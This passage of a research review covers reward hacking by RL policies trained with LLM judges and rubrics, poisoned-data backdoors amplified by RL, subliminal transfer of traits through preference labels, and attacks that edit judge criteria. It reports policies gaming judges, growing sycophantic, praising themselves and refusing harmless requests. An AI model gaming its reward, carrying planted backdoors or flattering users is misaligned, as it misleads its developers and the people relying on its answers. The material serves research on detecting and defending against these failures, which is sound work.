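Some of these habits come from the judge's mistakes and others from rubrics that omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

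Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge in the same way.

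The judge's mistakes that the policies exploited were mostly about content, so responses could earn points by sounding relevant, without any stock phrase. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly identical and hardly changed during training.

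A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After training with it, outside models still preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria for whether a response includes something, which a policy can meet by adding more claims.

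A planted phrase could raise an answer's score under this kind of rubric without misleading the judge. If one criterion is that the answer "encourages follow-up questions", closing with "feel free to ask" satisfies it, so replacing the judge would not remove that reward.

### Rubric dropout and other countermeasures

According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some of the rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

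How much dropout helps against a phrase should depend on why the judge rewards it. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and the phrase leads the judge to wrongly award one of them, worth 0.1 points. If dropout removes a random half of the criteria and doubles the weight of the rest, the phrase adds 0.2 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The average gain is still 0.1, so dropout can only help by making the reward less consistent. If the phrase raises the judge's scores on every criterion, it adds points whichever criteria remain. Dropout also would not change the CHERRL bonus, because that bonus is separate from the rubric.

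The stricter grading in *OPD Before RL* is better suited to catching planted claims. For criteria about content, the judge must quote the lines that support its verdict, and the grading procedure checks those lines. If a response includes a claim that it was checked but no derivation, the judge has no supporting lines to quote. This would not stop a warm closing or a favorite word added to a complete answer.

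Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when scores from the outside models peaked. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. The method needs no other judge, but it shows only that useful learning has stopped, not which habit has replaced it.

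### Does the phrase spread to prompts where it earns nothing?

A judge might reward a phrase only in medical answers, but the policy uses the same parameters to write about everything, so the phrase may spread to other topics. Suppose the phrase raises the score by 0.5 points on 10% of prompts and lowers it by 0.02 points on the rest. Using it everywhere raises the average score by 0.032 points, so training favors using it on every prompt if the policy can't distinguish the two kinds. A policy that can distinguish them scores higher by using the phrase only where it raises the score. If the phrase doesn't lower the score elsewhere, the reward doesn't discourage its use there.

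In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a model learned to follow wrong suggestions. It resembles a policy that cannot tell when a behavior will be rewarded, because following those suggestions would have earned no reward, but they looked just like the helpful ones from training. By contrast, the names that Fu and colleagues planted with DPO appeared mostly on prompts with the trigger.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attack on AI agents that falls between these extremes. Poisoned fine-tuning data taught the models to consult an outside, attacker-controlled tool that could always return correct answers. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on held-out prompts. The tool's replies could also give a model lasting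 brand preferences that appeared even when it did not call the tool.

Broad traits may carry over more easily than stock phrases. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on training that rewarded qualities such as honesty and fairness in health, law, business and other fields. The improvement extended to separately built evaluations, even though only a small amount of this data was mixed into a broader training set. The data covered many subjects and deliberately taught general qualities, so a judge's preference for one closing sentence in one field might not spread as far.

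In CHERRL, training with a bonus for self-praise may also have affected writing outside the training task. The policy trained on HealthBench with this bonus scored 3.3 on a general writing benchmark, compared with 4.1 for the policy trained without it. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the policy praised itself in its stories and letters or wrote worse in some other way.

The variety of the training tasks may determine whether a policy uses a favored phrase in only a few kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that enough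 variety in training can make reasoning about how to get reward dominant, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start.

By the same logic, task variety should work against a phrase that only a medical judge overrates, because the phrase doesn't work on most tasks. But if one judge grades every task and overrates the phrase in all of them, more variety could favor the phrase over tricks that work in only one field.

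## Can manipulated labels change a policy that never sees the planted text?

Yes, in controlled experiments, a judge's labels on lists of numbers changed which animal a model preferred, even though the data never mentioned animals. These effects were mostly small and seemed to occur only when the judge and the policy were the same model. Editing a judge's written criteria had more practical effects and also changed policies from model families other than the judge's.

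### Labels on lists of numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. In the first experiments, a model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer cats too.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone could change a policy. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, had no instructions about animals and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model, instructed to love cats, judged them.

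The judge did not write a verdict. The researchers calculated how probable each list was under the cat instructions and under neutral ones:

score = ln p(list | cat instructions) − ln p(list | neutral instructions)

The highest-scoring list became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected response. After training the policy with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the researchers asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal.

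They also trained one policy on the same pairs with every label reversed, and a control policy on pairs labeled by a judge given only neutral instructions. The table shows how far each policy's preference for the judge's animal differed from the control's, apparently in percentage points.

| Judge's animal | Original labels | Reversed labels | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
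| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

Reversing the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, so the lists themselves cannot explain it. There was hardly any effect for pandas. A second round of writing, labeling and DPO narrowed the gap for all three animals.

### How a label can carry a preference

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, but 30,000 labels can carry 30,000 bits. The judge also determined which lists formed each pair. There are 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected list from five, so the judge's choice can carry about 4.3 bits per prompt. The paper's description of "one bit per sample" therefore understates the judge's influence.

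Suppose the cat instructions make the judge slightly more likely to write the digit 7. Chosen lists then contain slightly more 7s than rejected ones, and DPO teaches the policy to write more of them. Because the policy and the judge are the same model, the parameter changes that produce more 7s may also make the policy more likely to answer "cat". Each pair has almost no effect, but the effects add up over thousands of pairs.

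Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this in one step of GRPO:

change in preference ≈ η × sum of A(c) × k(c) over all responses c

Here η is the learning rate, A(c) is the advantage of response c, and k(c) measures how much more likely c becomes when the policy's parameters shift toward preferring the animal. Training moves the policy toward preferring the animal if the judge gives higher scores to responses with a high k. If the scores are unrelated to k, the products roughly cancel, however strong the judge's own preference is.

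### Scores during reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi tested this with two small policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the policy's own starting model, which was either instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list, not a written rating. Any list that broke the format rules, for instance by including the animal's name, got the lowest score in its group.

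The researchers trained policies in pairs that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but whose judges had different preferences. For example, one judge preferred sloths and the other preferred lemurs. After 80 steps, the researchers compared how much the probability of one name relative to the other had changed in each policy.

Two of the 48 combinations of policy, type of judge, type of list and animals were excluded because the policy rarely followed the format. In 18 of the other 46, the paired policies diverged toward their judges' preferences by more than chance would explain. But the effects were small, with the ratio between the two names' probabilities differing by only 2% to 18% between the paired policies. Sampled answers changed in only two of the twelve combinations tested, which could be chance. Similarly, the DPO models ranked planted content higher without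 writing it much.

To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi split the reward into a part the two judges shared and a part on which they differed. Removing the second part eliminated the effect in both combinations they tested, though the policy still moved about as far from its starting point. That part accounted for only a few percent of the reward's variance.

The judge's scores reflected the animal's name itself, not only a liking for the animal. Judges scored invented words higher when they shared letters with the name. With numbers, including the name in the instructions led a judge to score larger or smaller numbers higher, and most of this bias remained when "hate" replaced "love". In training, the preference transferred in five of six combinations with "love" and in three with "hate".

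Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the last step, six of twelve combinations showed a clear effect, but in two of those six the policy had moved away from the trait its judge was told to value. The largest shifts in the policies' implied choices were about one percentage point.

### Does the judge have to be the same model?

Kim and Choi detected no transfer of preference in any of the 46 combinations that used a judge from the other model family, or in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, some of them from the policy's own family. These judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favored different lists, and their choices did not push the policy toward that animal. The cross-family comparisons used only eight pairs of runs per combination, so they could have missed small effects.

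The labels Magistrali and colleagues used also depended on access to the judge's probabilities for whole lists. When they instead asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", as an ordinary judge might be asked to choose, the effect was opposite to what was expected. On every question, the policy trained on the original labels favored cats less than the policy trained on reversed labels did. The same happened for lions and pandas on most questions. A judge fine-tuned to prefer the animal produced the expected result for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

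Someone who can choose which pairs enter a dataset may not need a matching model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with 740,000 real preference pairs. They measured how much telling a small OLMo model to be sycophantic (to agree with and flatter the user) strengthened its preference for each chosen response. They then kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs without changing any labels. Five models became more sycophantic after DPO on these pairs than after DPO on a random selection. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

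Real pairs cover many subjects, and keeping only 3.4% of them allows much stronger selection than labeling lists of numbers. An outsider who controls only the labels has less influence over the data than someone who chooses which pairs to keep.

### A habit passed on by ordinary training

Labels can also pass on a habit when nobody tries to manipulate them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterward. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model abandoning a correct answer.

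Much of the increase came from pairs where a rule always chose the larger model's response. That model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. The pairs labeled by GPT-4.1 had less than half the effect of the full dataset, perhaps because their responses came from many models. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference.

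Planted text could have a similar side effect. If an outsider got one model in a response pool to end its answers with the sentence about checking, and the judge overrated that sentence, the judge would choose that model's responses more often. The policy might then learn the model's other habits even if it never writes the sentence. None of these experiments tested this.

### Changing the judge's criteria

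An outsider could also edit the judge's instructions instead of the responses. Developers usually check a judge against human preferences on a benchmark, then use it to label other data. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for edits that would pass this check but make the judge less accurate on a target dataset.

The researchers showed a language model examples presented as the judge's mistakes and asked it to improve the criteria. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target examples were pairs the judge had labeled correctly. They kept the versions of the criteria that performed at least as well as the originals on held-out benchmark pairs, then picked the one with the lowest accuracy on the target data.

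The edited criteria looked reasonable. One version included an instruction to penalize unrequested context and explanations. In blind comparisons, both human and AI evaluators tended to prefer the edited criteria to the originals.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on 20,000 pairs per dataset, using labels from either the original or the edited criteria. To produce the win rates in the table, DeepSeek-V3 compared Llama-based policies trained on the two sets of labels. A rate below 50% means the policy trained with the edited criteria did worse.

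| Measure | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on benchmark data | 72.8% → 73.2% | 67.4% → 69.1% |
| Judge's accuracy on target data | 61.9% → 52.4% | 69.8% → 62.7% |
| Win rate after training and testing on target data | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Win rate after training and testing on benchmark data | 43.1% | 33.7% |

On the target data, label accuracy fell by 9.5 and 7.1 percentage points, and the policies' win rates were 9.8 and 8.3 points below 50%. These figures are close, but they don't show that each point of lost label accuracy lowers the win rate by a point, because accuracy is measured on labels and win rate on whole answers. A reward model also selected the best of four answers from each policy before the comparison, so the gap between single answers may differ.

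The benchmark results are more surprising because policies trained on the judge's new labels did worse, even though the judge's accuracy there had risen slightly. Accuracy does not show how many labels changed. On helpfulness, the original criteria were wrong on 27.2% of benchmark pairs and the edited ones on 26.8%. If the two versions made no mistakes on the same pairs, they would disagree on 54% of the labels. A policy can therefore learn quite different preferences from two judges with the same accuracy.

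Using several judges helped only partly, since they all followed the same edited criteria. A majority vote of three judges reduced the loss of accuracy on helpfulness from 9.5 to 5.8 points. In another harmlessness test, it reduced the loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points.

In the reported examples, the helpfulness policy gave one-token answers where a short explanation would have been better, and the harmlessness policy refused harmless requests. Nobody had planted a phrase, so a search for planted text could not have detected these failures.

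### What a phrase count can miss

A developer needs to measure separately whether a policy repeats the sentence about checking and whether its behavior changes. Searching the policy's answers for the sentence would reveal none of the changes in these experiments, and a policy becoming more sycophantic or terse would not be evidence that the sentence had spread.

Comparing a policy trained on manipulated labels with one trained on the same responses with clean labels is a better test than comparing the policy before and after training, because training changes a policy for many reasons. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the change that paired policies shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the change due to their judges' different preferences. Reversing the labels is a further check, because an effect caused by the labels should usually change direction.

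Behavioral tests can also miss a change if they use a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a model instructed to love wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals when tested with the training system prompt, which called it ChatGPT, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default system prompt.

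That experiment used numbers written by another model, not labels. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added ones. But Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA by training only the parameters that represent input tokens, even in models where LoRA had not produced it.

Hu and colleagues also developed a way to inspect preference data before training. The method searches for an instruction that would make a model favor the chosen responses, then expresses that instruction in words. On the pairs they had selected for sycophancy or harmful behavior, at least one of three attempts revealed the trait for almost every model. Some attempts failed, and one of these produced only a friendly line about a movie. A single instruction may capture only the strongest pattern in a dataset,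 so the method could easily miss a sentence planted in a small share of the responses.
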